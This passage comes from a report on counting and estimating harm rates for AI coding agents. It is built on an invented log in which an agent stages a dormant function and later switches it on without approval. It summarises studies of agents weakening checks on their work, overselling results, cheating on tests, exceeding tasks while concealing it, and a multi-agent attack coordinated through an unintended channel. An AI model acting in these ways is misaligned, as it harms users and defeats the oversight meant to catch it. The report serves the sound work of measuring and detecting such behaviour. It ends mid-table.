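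Road-safety researchers have proposed a similar unit. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure* (2015) defines exposure as events, limited in space and time, that could lead to an accident, for example by bringing road users close together. Each event is a trial in the sense of probability theory, and risk is the proportion of events that end in an accident. According to the paper, the risk per event should usually fall as exposure rises, because road users learn from repeated events. Agents may not behave this way, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the hazard at an agent's tenth decision point equals the hazard at its first.

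In a chain, most decision points can't end in harm directly. Of the 12,120 points in the invented log, 12,000 are staging points, where the worst the agent can do is add code that is switched off. The pooled rate of 0.08% is therefore an average over 12,000 points with no immediate chance of harm and 120 points with a chance of 8.3%. If the agent had split its ordinary work into twice as many merges, the pooled rate would have fallen by almost half with no change in what it staged or enabled. An analyst who counts decision points should publish the two hazards separately, because they are much easier to interpret than their average.

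It is also hard to say when an agent "could" have acted. In the invented log, the analyst counted merged changes. Another might count every tool call, since the agent could have begun writing the dormant function at any moment. A third might leave out changes to the shop's help pages, where such a function would be out of place.

Road safety researchers have debated for decades how to count opportunities for harm. They largely agree that exposure means the number of opportunities for a crash, according to FHWA, but have asked whether a pedestrian is exposed on a pavement separated from traffic, or when crossing a street with no vehicles on it. They have measured exposure by counting pedestrians, lanes crossed, miles walked, hours travelled, trips and even the whole population of an area, usually choosing a measure based on which data they could feasibly collect. People studying agents will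 probably do the same and count whatever the harness writes to the log, because that is easiest.

Anthropic had no reliable way to link customers' separate API requests into sessions, so it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls. This let it compare thousands of customers' agents on the same terms, but it couldn't reconstruct how single actions combined into longer sequences. An analyst with such data could count edits to live configurations but not enabling points, because identifying an enabling point requires seeing the earlier staging step, which would be in a separate, unlinked record.

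Anthropic adds that its sample overrepresents work with many tool calls in a row. In the example with short and long sessions, the long ones are half of the open sessions but contain five-sixths of the staging points, so an average over points mostly describes long sessions.

### Cutting the steps more finely

The number of decision points also depends on how finely someone divides the log. Suppose an updated harness records each merge as two events, a proposal and its acceptance, and each configuration edit as a write and a reload. An analyst who counts both events in each pair gets twice as many decision points as before.

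| | Original log | Every point split in two |
|---|---|---|
| Staging hazard | 40/12,000 = 0.33% | 40/24,000 = 0.17% |
| Enabling hazard | 10/120 = 8.3% | 10/240 = 4.2% |
| Harms per decision point | 10/12,120 = 0.08% | 10/24,240 = 0.04% |
| Harms per first step taken | 10/40 = 25% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Harms per open session | 10/2,000 = 0.5% | 10/2,000 = 0.5% |

All three rates based on decision points fall by half, although the agent did the same things. The other two rates don't change, because the update creates no new sessions or functions. Comparisons between steps can also change when the agent's behavior doesn't. The enabling hazard is 25 times the staging hazard in both columns, but it would be 50 times as high if the update split only the merges.

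The count of 240 half-points is slightly too high, because if the agent enables the function in the first half of a point, the chain is complete and the second half is no longer an opportunity. If this happened in five of the ten cases, 235 half-points would remain, with a hazard of 10/235, or 4.26%. The probability of enabling the function somewhere within an original point would then be 1 − (1 − 0.0426)², or 8.3%, the same as before. Splitting the points therefore changes the probability per point but not the probability over a fixed piece of work.

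Researchers divide the same kind of record differently. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts each thought, action and result as a separate step, whereas earlier work by Bouzenia and Pradel counts the three together as one iteration. If the 12,120 decision points were iterations of this kind, counting each part separately would give 36,360 steps and a rate of 0.03% instead of 0.08% (calculated here). The finer count isn't a problem in the paper itself, which converts every agent's record to the same format before comparing the lengths of successful and failed runs.

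It can also be hard to tell which unit a paper used. Bouke had a second person identify what 30 published evaluations counted as an attempt, and the two readings agreed only half the time. The disagreements were mostly in papers that used "turn", "tool call" and "run" interchangeably.

An analyst can reduce the problem by defining decision points by events that don't depend on how the harness logs them, such as one merged change or one new value of a live setting. Publishing the number of decision points per session also helps. The invented log has 6.06 per open session, and a reader can multiply that by the rate per decision point to recover the 0.5% per open session.

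## What current evaluations and incident reports count

To convert a published rate into another unit, a reader needs to know how many units each run contained. Many publications don't give this number. Bouke looked for it, among other things, in 102 agent-safety evaluations and 22 incident reports dated between January 2025 and September 2026.

### An audit of 102 evaluations

Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings and the publications of AI developers and safety institutes, followed citations, and stopped after two consecutive rounds of queries found nothing new. Bouke included evaluations in which the agent took more than one step and the test measured, for example, unauthorised actions or whether the agent stopped when a task was impossible. This excluded tests of whether a chatbot refuses a single request. For each evaluation, Bouke filled in the same form, noting what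 counts as one attempt by the agent, how many attempts the agent gets (its budget), which outcomes the evaluation distinguishes and which records are released.

The evaluations used 17 different units of attempt, including a single tool call and a minute of clock time, even after Bouke had merged different names for the same unit. In 53 evaluations, the only unit was a whole run, episode or task, or the researchers stated no budget in the unit they used. In evaluations of agents under oversight, researchers usually set a harmful side task that takes several steps and score the whole episode as one trial.

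A rate per run is close to a rate per open session if the test environment makes the harm possible in every run. It is useful for runs of similar length, but a reader who doesn't know that length can't use it to estimate the risk in longer or shorter runs. If harm occurs in 10% of runs, every run uses its full budget, and the risk is the same at each turn, then the risk per turn is 0.7% with a budget of 15 turns and 0.07% with a budget of 150. The evaluations Bouke audited include both of these budgets, as well as budgets of six tool calls and of 9,000 seconds.

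Seventy-nine evaluations, many of them the same ones, also do not separate running out of budget from failing at the task. If a run of a multi-step task stops at its limit just after the agent has staged a dormant function, nobody knows whether the agent would have enabled it. A reader who can't identify such runs will count them as runs in which the agent held back. Bouke also recorded a "no" when a paper didn't mention the distinction, so some of the research teams may have the information without having published it.

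With step-by-step records, a reader could recalculate a result in a different unit or look for first steps that the original researchers did not label. Bouke found such records for 26 evaluations, complete for 20 and partial for six. Nine of the 26 use the whole run as their unit (counted here from Bouke's table), so a reader may be able to calculate a rate per step for them. Bouke could not establish whether records were available for another 43 evaluations.

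### Disagreement about the unit

Bouke and a second reader, who did not know Bouke's answers, often disagreed about what an evaluation counted as one chance for harm. They agreed on this unit of attempt in only 50% of 30 evaluations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.39), but agreed in 90% of cases on whether an evaluation recorded harmful or rule-breaking outcomes at all.

Half of the 30 evaluations came from the group with step-by-step records, so the 50% may not hold for all 102. But the later corrections support the same conclusion. Bouke tightened the rules for the form and settled 550 answers about 50 evaluations in a third pass. The final answer matched both earlier readings in 231 cases and neither in 57, and the unit of attempt was among the answers that changed most often. The other 52 evaluations had only one reading, so the totals of 17 and 53 are approximate.

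The audit has other limits. It is a preprint by a single author, who chose the questions to suit a particular model of how risk builds up over an agent's attempts, so an evaluation can serve its own purpose well and still do badly on them. The 102 evaluations are also not a random sample of the field. Bouke checked whether the doubtful answers mattered and found that reversing all of them would raise the number of evaluations that don't distinguish running out of budget from failure from 79 to 90. Even on the most generous reading, none of the evaluations with step-by-step records contained everything the full model needs.

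### Fixing the unit in advance

Bouke lists three requirements for estimating a risk per attempt from logs. Runs must end at a limit set by the design, not because of something that happened during the run. The researchers must know or control how often the environment lets an attempted step take effect. They must also define the unit of attempt in advance and apply it identically across conditions.

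Fixing the unit in advance matters because the same models can rank differently under different units. Suppose the web shop's operator tries a newer model in another 2,000 open sessions, and it causes 12 harms, against ten in the original log. The new model also makes smaller changes, so it passes through 24,000 decision points instead of 12,120.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per open session | 10/2,000 = 0.5% | 12/2,000 = 0.6% |
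| Harms per decision point | 10/12,120 = 0.08% | 12/24,000 = 0.05% |

An analyst who sees both rows before choosing a unit can report that the newer model is a fifth worse or about two-fifths better. (With so few harms, the difference in the first row could easily be chance.)

Using the same unit to count opportunities for harm matters most in tests of safeguards. Suppose the operator requires the agent to explain each configuration change in a separate turn before making it. The agent then needs more turns for the same work, so the rate of harm per turn falls even if the new rule prevents no harm.

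An analyst can choose a poor unit in advance, which is another reason to publish the counts in the other units. Bouke also asks researchers to state whether the agent knows its budget, which was unclear for 90 of the 102 evaluations. An agent that knows it has three turns left may behave differently from one that doesn't, so a rate measured under one budget may not hold under another.

### Alerts at OpenAI

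Figures from real use have larger but often vaguer denominators than most tests. In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of automatic checks on its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the checks covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

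If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the moderate alerts amount to at most one in 20,000 trajectories, or 0.005% (calculated here). The share of genuine cases is lower because the 1,000 alerts include the staff's tests.

The alert figure helps show how many cases OpenAI's reviewers had to look at. It is much less useful for measuring a harm that takes several steps, because the denominator includes every trajectory, even those where the agent couldn't have completed the steps. If only 1% of 20 million trajectories had the necessary access, the same 1,000 alerts would equal 0.5% of those 200,000 trajectories. OpenAI could presumably count these trajectories from its access records, but an outside reader can't.

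The numerator is uncertain too, because alerts can flag harmless actions and miss harmful ones. OpenAI says the checks flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others. That is reassuring about misbehaviour people notice, but an employee is unlikely to report a dormant function that looks like a test aid. If a different trajectory enables the function a week later, neither trajectory may look suspicious by itself. The absence of top-level alerts also applies only to the models OpenAI was using at the time. By July, it had paused internal access to its long-running model because of unwanted behaviour.

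### Sessions from open-source developers

Outsiders can check more of the work behind *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research lab Transluce. It covers about 8,600 coding sessions, some from Transluce and the rest from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. A language model judged each session for "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, and "overselling", in which it gives the user a false picture of what it has achieved. Cases counted as severe if they were blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. A second model then challenged every severe verdict.

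| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |

Transluce's conclusion gives the 1.9% and 1.8% figures as shares of all the transcripts, but they apply only to SWE-chat. For monitor evasion, the share across both groups of transcripts would be about 1.1% (calculated here).

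Transluce counts affected sessions, so a session with five severe cases counts the same as a session with one. It found severe monitor evasion in one in 53 of the sessions it judged. SWE-chat contains 6,000 sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls, an average of about 10.5 prompts and 59 tool calls per session. If the judged sessions were of average length and each affected session had one case, the rate is about one case per 550 prompts or per 3,100 tool calls (calculated here).

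Monitor evasion can't occur in a session where nobody requires a check, and Transluce points out that many coding sessions have none. The 1.9% is a rate over all sessions, so the rate over sessions with a check must be higher. Transluce did not publish the number of sessions with a check, but if half of all sessions had one, the rate would be 3.8%. It also notes that a single user accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half of the total. That user's projects had explicit rules for code review, which may be why. With so many cases from one user, the 1.9% could change a lot if the dataset included one more such user or one fewer.

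These results apply to chains of steps because the judge read the whole transcript and could connect an early instruction to a later violation. But an agent could add the web shop's dormant function, pass every required review, and later change the setting with its normal permissions. Neither rate would include the resulting harm, because the agent would have evaded no check and told the user nothing false. A chain across two sessions would be even harder to find because the judge saw only one session at a time. Transluce also reports that its judges had difficulty detecting omissions, such as a review the agent never started, because confirming that something did not happen requires reading the entire transcript.

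### Complaints per message and per session

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They counted episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. A language model flagged 29,896 possible episodes, and a second check kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Human experts reviewed a sample of 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

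The study is a real example of how much the unit matters. In some sessions, the developer used the agent inside a code editor, and in others through a command line, where people tend to delegate larger tasks. Tang and colleagues report episodes per turn, or user message. The per-session figures below are this report's own calculations from the paper's percentages, which imply that about 65% of the episodes came from editor sessions.

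| | Code editor | Command line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median user messages per session | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Episodes per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 | 2.6 |
| Episodes per session | about 0.85 | about 0.68 | about 1.3 |

Agents in editors appear to cause more than two and a half times as many problems per message as agents on the command line. Most of the difference disappears when problems are counted per session, because command-line sessions contain more messages. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the editor, since the two groups also used different agents for different work.

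Sessions in the same project were not independent. A session had at least one episode 51.9% of the time if the previous session in the same code repository had one, compared with 33.6% if it did not. An uncorrected problem may carry over, or some projects may be harder and some developers quicker to object. Whatever the cause, it would be safer to calculate the error bars from differences between repositories than to treat neighbouring sessions as independent trials.

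The study captures little of the harm that develops quietly, because it counts an episode only when a developer objects. Nobody objects to a dormant function that seems useful, and by the time someone notices the exposed customer records, the session may be long over. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes, or about one per 1,900 sessions (calculated here), with damage that was hard to reverse, such as a release the developer had not confirmed. The language model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample, so the count of 11 could easily be off by several. The count also excludes damage that developers missed or repaired without comment.

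### Lists of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. It had 44 cases by June 2026, but it has no denominator. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

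The way the cases were selected makes it impossible to calculate an incident rate from them. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and, after a quick review, kept those it considered most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in the assessment shared the remaining two anonymously. These proportions reflect who publishes detailed reports more than whose agents misbehave, so ranking developers by number of cases would penalise the most open ones. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

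METR lists only deliberate acts, so its list omits accidents that a definition based on effects would include. The list still helps analysts write down the chain that leads to a harm, because it shows which steps agents have taken. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something, so an analyst may want to compare the agent's account of its work with the log.

Individual incident reports give more detail but seldom more numbers. Of the 22 incidents Bouke audited, 12 happened during evaluations, six in internal tests, and only one in ordinary deployment. The reports describe the attempt that succeeded, but not how many out-of-scope attempts came before it or how many the environment blocked. Readers therefore can't calculate how often the agent's attempts led to harm, even for a single incident. However, Bouke was able to calculate from OpenAI's report on the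 Hugging Face attack that the agents were 47 times as likely to discuss a task on their message board if no model had ever solved it.

Santoro notes that reported harms could double in a year because systems fail more often, because people detect or report more of the harms, or because people use twice as many systems. For self-driving cars, regulators can separate these explanations because they know how many miles the cars drove as well as how many crashed. The nearest equivalent for the web shop would be a monthly count of open sessions, which the operator could take from access records even in months without an incident.

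## Rules for unfinished, repeated and shared chains

Two analysts can agree on a unit and still get different rates from the same log if they treat unfinished, repeated or shared chains differently. In the invented web shop log, the agent staged 40 functions and switched on ten. The other 30 were still off when their sessions ended, and the right way to count them depends on why they were still off.

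### Chains that stop short

Suppose the analyst goes back to those sessions and sorts the chains by how they ended. These numbers are invented too.

| How the chain ended | Staged functions | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed: the function went live without approval | 10 | One harm |
| Abandoned: the agent finished its work and never tried to switch the function on | 14 | No harm, but the function stays in the denominator |
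| Blocked: the agent tried to switch it on, and a check rejected the edit because of a release freeze | 6 | One attempt and no harm; the function stays in the denominator |
| Censored: the session reached its time limit while the agent was still working | 10 | Outcome unknown; report the number separately |

An abandoned chain belongs in the denominator because the agent had an opportunity to cause harm and didn't take it. Dropping the 14 abandoned chains would raise the propensity per staged function from 25% to 38% (10/26).

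A chain is censored when observation ends before the agent finishes or abandons it. Treating the ten censored chains as harmless gives 25% (10/40), leaving them out gives 33% (10/30), and assuming all would have gone live gives 50% (20/40). A reader who knows how many chains were censored can work out this range. Estimators that use the observed part of each censored session can narrow the range.

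Setting those ten sessions aside only works if the time limit had nothing to do with what the agent was doing. If a monitor had shut them down because the agent had opened the live settings, they would probably be the ten most dangerous sessions in the log, and setting them aside would hide that. Bouke therefore puts shutdown by a monitor in a separate category from running out of budget.

Abandonment is hard to recognise when the agent has no working way to stop. In one incident Bouke audited, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times. An analyst who saw only that the session went on would record that the agent persisted, so the log should include each attempt to stop and whether the harness carried it out.

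Harm still counts if the agent stops after causing it. Bouke describes another Anthropic model that had already broken into a machine when it realised the machine was unrelated to its task and ended the attack.

### Attempts and effects

A blocked chain does the customers no harm, but it does reveal something about the agent. Bouke separates the agent's part from the environment's with a short equation:

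e = a × b

Here e is the probability that the harm takes effect at a given opportunity, and a is the probability that the agent attempts the step. The yield, b, is the probability that the environment lets an attempted step take effect.

In the log, the agent tried to switch on 16 of the 40 staged functions, so a is 40%. Ten of the 16 attempts took effect, so b is 62.5%, and the product is the familiar 25%. The same works per enabling point. If each blocked function had one rejected edit and the 120 enabling points include those edits, a is 16/120, or 13.3%, and e is again 8.3%. (Both calculations assume no attempts in the censored sessions beyond those in the log.)

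Attempts and effects need separate columns because a safeguard can change the number of effects without changing the number of attempts. If the shop ended its release freezes and the agent behaved as before, 16 functions would go live instead of ten. If a check rejected every such edit, none would go live, even though the agent would be trying just as often. An operator who took that zero to mean the agent was safer might later give it access to a system without the check.

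*LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (Ivanov, 2025) shows how much the second column can add. Ivanov gave seven models a quiz that they could pass only by cheating, told them not to cheat, and restricted their access to the files. Each model had 25 runs. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 had similar success rates, with o4-mini managing to cheat in three runs (12%) and o3 in two (8%), but o4-mini had tried in 23 runs and o3 in only four.

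For o4-mini, a is 92%, and 3 of the 23 runs with an attempt succeeded (13%). The 13% depends partly on the model's choices as well as the sandbox. A run counted as a success only if the model got a message that every answer was correct, and in some runs a model found the answers but then admitted defeat instead of altering the answer file, so those chains were abandoned rather than blocked. The 13% is also a rate per run, and one run can contain several attempts. If each of the 23 runs had room for two independent attempts, a yield of about 7% per attempt would produce 13% per run (calculated here).

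Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models a tool for bank transfers and a limit of $1,000 per transfer. They measured attempted prohibited transfers in a setup that blocked them all, and completed ones in a setup that let them all through. On prompts that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of cases in the first setup and completed them in 41% in the second. Bouke mistakenly treats these figures as measurements from the same runs, which would imply a yield of one half. But 41/82 isn't a yield, because the yield was 0 in the first setup and 1 in the second by design.

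It is unclear why the second figure is so much lower. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to execution constraints or enforcement, but the setup that measured effects had no enforcement. The second figure may be lower because it was divided by the runs from both setups. Each setup had 50 runs of this kind, and Yu and colleagues give the total as 100. If the model broke the limit in 41 of the 50 runs in each setup, it attempted a violation in 82 of 100 runs and completed one in 41 of 100. That would fit their statement that the model saw the same information in both setups and ran without random variation. However, in one of the paper's examples the model splits a payment in one setup but not in the other, which counts against this explanation.

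The yield also depends on which attempts the agent makes. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a study of security policies for agents, reports a test of one policy without an agent. The policy blocked all six prohibited actions and none of the 14 legitimate ones, but it let through both requests chosen to exploit known gaps in its rules. Pooling the six prohibited actions with these two requests gives a yield of 2/8, which mostly reflects how the researchers chose the actions. An analyst should therefore record the kind of attempt next to its result.

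A chain stays open after a blocked attempt because the freeze will end and the agent can try again, so the session continues to contribute enabling points. In a pilot in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, every attack run with a blocked action still completed its legitimate task, but those tasks didn't need the blocked actions. The two harmless upload runs that the policy blocked did not finish.

Bouke found that only 23 of 102 published evaluations distinguish blocked attempts from effective ones, and only 11 of those 23 do so fully.

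### Weighting a chain that has only begun

An operator whose shop has had no incidents may still have many dormant functions. The operator can count each of these unfinished chains as a fraction equal to its chance of being completed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for damage to reactor cores, which is far too rare to study by counting cases. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme goes back to a review group's recommendation in 1978 and the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident.

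NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Each year, a contractor screens 100 to 200 reports from plant operators and discards about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts judge how close the plant came to core damage, using a calculation when a simpler review is not enough. If an event occurred that could have led to core damage, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If safety equipment was out of order but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while it was unavailable. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a "significant precursor" if it is at least one in a thousand.

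*An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes these events as parts of postulated accident scenarios that additional events could complete. A dormant function in the web shop fits that description and is most like the equipment that is out of order. NRC counts the whole time the equipment could not do its job, even if the operator discovered the fault late. By the same rule, exposure from a dormant function starts when it can first be switched on, even if nobody finds it until later.

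In the invented log, weighting gives 40 × 25% = 10 harms expected from all 40 chains at the moment of staging. The ten completed chains are those harms, so adding the two figures would give 20 and count every harm twice. Each chain should get a single weight, based on what the analyst knows at the time of the count: 1 if it is complete, 0 if it has lapsed, and its remaining chance of completion if it is still open. Under a comparable NRC rule, when an event involves both a possible start of an accident and faulty equipment, analysts do both calculations and keep the higher result instead of adding them.

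An old chain may have less than a 25% chance of still ending in harm. Suppose the operator finds eight open functions. Five are new and have a 25% chance each. The other three are in sessions where only two more edits to the live configuration are planned. With a hazard of 1/12 per edit, each of those three has a 16% chance of going live (1 − (11/12)²). The expected number of harms from all eight is 5 × 25% + 3 × 16%, or about 1.7.

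The weight should come from different data than the chains it is applied to. The 25% comes from the invented log, so multiplying it by 40 was bound to give ten. The NRC takes its probabilities from models of individual plants, and those models include failures that have not happened. Coding agents have no equally developed models, so an analyst has to rely on earlier logs or on tests that start in the middle of a chain. The result will be rough, because ten completions out of 40 are compatible with a true propensity from about 14% to 40%, even if the chains are independent.

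For this reason the weighted figure should have its own column. In its trend data, NRC keeps the number of precursors, an integrated index and the exposure time separate. Its precursor categories overlap, but it also has a combined category in which each precursor appears once.

### Several chances after one first step

After staging the function, the agent may edit the live configuration several times, and the analyst has to decide where one chance ends and the next begins. The World Health Organization (WHO) had to solve a similar problem to measure how often health workers clean their hands. WHO's *Hand Hygiene Technical Reference Manual* (2009) distinguishes an indication, which is a reason to clean one's hands, from an opportunity, which is a moment when cleaning is necessary. When several indications coincide, they form one opportunity, because cleaning one's hands once satisfies them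 all.

In the manual's worked example, an observer identifies nine indications but counts six opportunities. The workers clean their hands at three of them, so compliance is 50%. Each of those three opportunities combines two indications, so counting by indication would give 6/9, or 67% (calculated here). The workers also clean their hands once without an indication, which doesn't count.

The equivalent rule for the web shop is to count each decision as one opportunity. If the agent changes five settings in a single edit, that is one enabling point, even if a check rejects the edit and the agent resubmits it a minute later. A new point begins when the situation has changed, for example because the freeze has ended or the agent has moved on to another task.

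WHO's instruction to look for the indication before the action is also useful, because it makes it harder for the outcome to influence the count. WHO also bars observers from recording an indication that depends on something they did not see. Likewise, an analyst whose log begins after a function appeared should not assume that the agent staged it.

Without a rule for retries, agents that keep retrying dominate the count. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict permissions and recorded at least one blocked action in 675 of 2,051 runs. A blocked action was any operation the rules denied, whether or not it was an attempt at harm. Network blocks occurred in 74% of these 675 runs but made up 90.5% of all blocked actions, because each affected run averaged 10.5 network blocks. Five of the 88 tasks produced half of all blocked actions.

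Even well-defined enabling points in one session are not independent trials, because the agent has the same instructions, and often the same plan, at each of them. Suppose that in a quarter of the sessions with a staged function the agent will switch it on at the first chance, and in the others it never will. The average hazard could still be 8.3%, the same as if the agent had an independent one-in-twelve chance of switching the function on at every point. But of the functions with six enabling points, independent chances would put 41% live, while fixed plans would still put 25% live.

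Statisticians measure how much information such resemblance costs with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of points per session and ρ is the correlation between points in the same session. The formula is most useful for events that can recur, such as edits that a check rejects. With about six points per session and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5. The 12,120 decision points in the log then give as much information about the rate of rejected edits as roughly 3,460 independent points, and the error bars should be almost twice as wide as if all the points were independent. If ρ were 1, the points would give little more information than one observation per session.

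The design effect is larger when sessions differ in length. In the earlier example, half of the open sessions had two staging points and half had ten. The average is six, but m should be the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, which is 8.7. With the same ρ, this raises the design effect to 4.8.

The harm can occur only once per session in this log, so splitting sessions into points adds no harms and no precision. With ten harms, the standard error is about a third of the rate, whether the rate is per session or per point. A more serious problem is that whole sessions can resemble each other, as they did within the repositories that Tang and colleagues studied. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether agents act on instructions that remain in their memory after someone has revoked them. When the prompt prohibited an action, agents took it anyway in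 12.9% of trials. One of the five scenarios, deleting backups, accounted for 83 of the 116 violations, and without it the rate was 4.6%. An analyst who treated the roughly 900 trials as independent would report 12.9% plus or minus two percentage points, although removing one scenario lowers the rate by about eight points.

Resampling whole sessions is a safer way to calculate error bars. The analyst draws 2,000 sessions at random from the 2,000 open ones, allowing repeats, keeps every decision point in each session drawn, and calculates the rate. After repeating this a few thousand times, the analyst reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. For ten harms in 2,000 sessions, this is about 0.2% to 0.85%. Bouke's estimator resamples in the same way, and draws whole groups of runs where the runs share a task or belong to one swarm of agents. For the web shop, the group could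 be a repository.

Resampling fails when the log contains no harms, because every resample also has none. The analyst can instead calculate the highest harm rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no harms. If the harm has probability p in each of n independent sessions, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 2,000 open sessions and no harm, the upper 95% bound is about 3/2,000, or 0.15% per session.

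Counting by decision point instead of by session does not strengthen the evidence. The bound falls to 3/12,120, or 0.025%, but open sessions average 6.06 decision points, so the bound per session is still 0.025% × 6.06, or 0.15%. Both bounds assume that sessions are independent. If the 2,000 sessions came from 50 repositories and the agent always behaved the same way within a repository, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the bound would be about 6% per repository.

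### Chains that several agents share

When one session stages the function and another enables it, the analyst should count one chain and one harm for the group of sessions that work on the repository, and record which session took which step. Counting the harm under both sessions would double the total. If the sessions used different models, any division of the harm between the models would be arbitrary, so it is better to publish a staging rate and an enabling rate for each model and a harm rate for the whole group.

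The denominator must also consist of groups. Three sessions that can edit the code and five that can edit the configuration form 15 possible pairs, but they share one repository where this harm can occur.

One chain can also harm several victims. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that staff evaluate each report "on a plant unit basis". In 2024 a single report described a faulty emergency diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant, and NRC lists it as a precursor twice, once for each of the two reactors. Counting it twice makes sense for a rate per reactor, because the fault raised the risk at both, but someone measuring how often generators fail should count it once. Similarly, if a dormant function in a shared code library went live in two web shops, that would be one completed chain and two harms to customers. An identifier for the common cause lets readers calculate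 either number.

When many agents work at the same time, the operator may want to know how likely it is that at least one of them causes the harm. If there are N independent agents and each causes it with probability F, the answer is

1 − (1 − F)ᴺ

With 200 agents and the invented log's 0.5% per open session, this is 63%. Bouke points out that agents can be dependent even if they can't communicate, because they may share a model, an environment or a task that is hard for all of them. If they are dependent, the probability lies between F and the smaller of 1 and N × F, which for the 200 agents is anywhere from 0.5% to 100%. It is lowest if either all the agents cause the harm or none does, and highest if no two of them ever cause it on the same occasion. Dependence changes how the harms cluster, but the expected number of agents that cause the harm is one in every case.

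Running more agents is also different from running one agent for longer. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing the harm and a 1% chance of completing its task properly at each attempt, and stops after either. Ten independent agents with ten attempts each have a 62% chance of causing the harm at least once. A single agent with 100 attempts has a 43% chance, because it often completes its task and stops before causing the harm (both figures calculated here from Bouke's formulas).

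The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for any counting rule. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 700 agents that took part, so an analyst could treat the whole attack as one event or each agent's part as a separate event.

For an incident rate, it seems right to count one event, because the agents acted together against one company. Bouke also lists it as one of 22 incidents. If each participating agent counted as an incident, this attack would count for more than 30 times as much as the other 21 combined. Counting agents would also make forecasts worse, because launching twice as many agents at once might bring 1,400 of them into what could still be a single attack.

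The 700 are the right numerator for the share of agents on the shared message board that joined the attack, which is 58%. This share describes the incident well but is weak evidence about the next one. If the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had decided independently, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But they were using the same board, and with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between agents, the design effect is about 600, so the 1,200 agents provide about as much information as two independent ones.

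The attack is also weak evidence of how likely a single agent is to start one. If 20,000 independent agents each had a one in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, the probability that at least one did would still be 86%. A developer should therefore report one incident in one launch, followed by how many agents ran, how many used the board and how many took part.

It may be difficult to tell which agents belong to one group. Seven of the 22 incidents Bouke audited involved several agents, which in every case communicated through a channel the environment was not meant to provide. An analyst who relied on the system's design would have treated those agents as isolated. The analyst therefore has to identify groups from the logs, which show which agents read or changed the same files and messages.

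## Estimating the risk at each decision point

Once an analyst has settled the counting rules, the next job is to turn a log into the probability that a run completes the chain. The calculation starts from the chain rule of probability. For a chain of steps a₁ to aₙ,

P(harm) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor after the first is the probability that the agent takes a step in the runs where it has already taken all the earlier ones. In the invented web shop log, the 0.5% per open session is 2% for staging multiplied by 25% for enabling after staging.

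Leaving out the condition can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the agent turns on an unapproved setting in 1% of all open sessions. Multiplying 2% by 1% gives 0.02%, which is 25 times too low, because an agent that has just written a function is much more likely to turn on that function's setting than an agent in an average session. The rule also covers only one order of steps. If the agent can turn the setting on before it adds the function, the analyst has to calculate the probability of each order and add the two.

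The 25% combines sessions with one enabling point and sessions with five, so an operator can't use it to work out how the risk builds up during a session or what a limit on the number of edits would achieve. The analyst needs the hazard at each point to estimate either.

### Risk sets and hazards

To estimate the hazard at a decision point, the analyst divides the number of events there by the number of runs in the risk set, which are the runs that could still have the event at that point. Medical researchers estimate the hazard of death in the same way. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* divides the number of deaths in each month by the number of patients alive at the end of the previous month.

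The table below follows the 40 sessions with a staged function from one enabling point to the next. The numbers are invented, but they add up to the totals already given for this log.

| Enabling point | Risk set | Function switched on | Work finished, function still off | Cut off by the time limit | Hazard of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4/40 = 10.0% |
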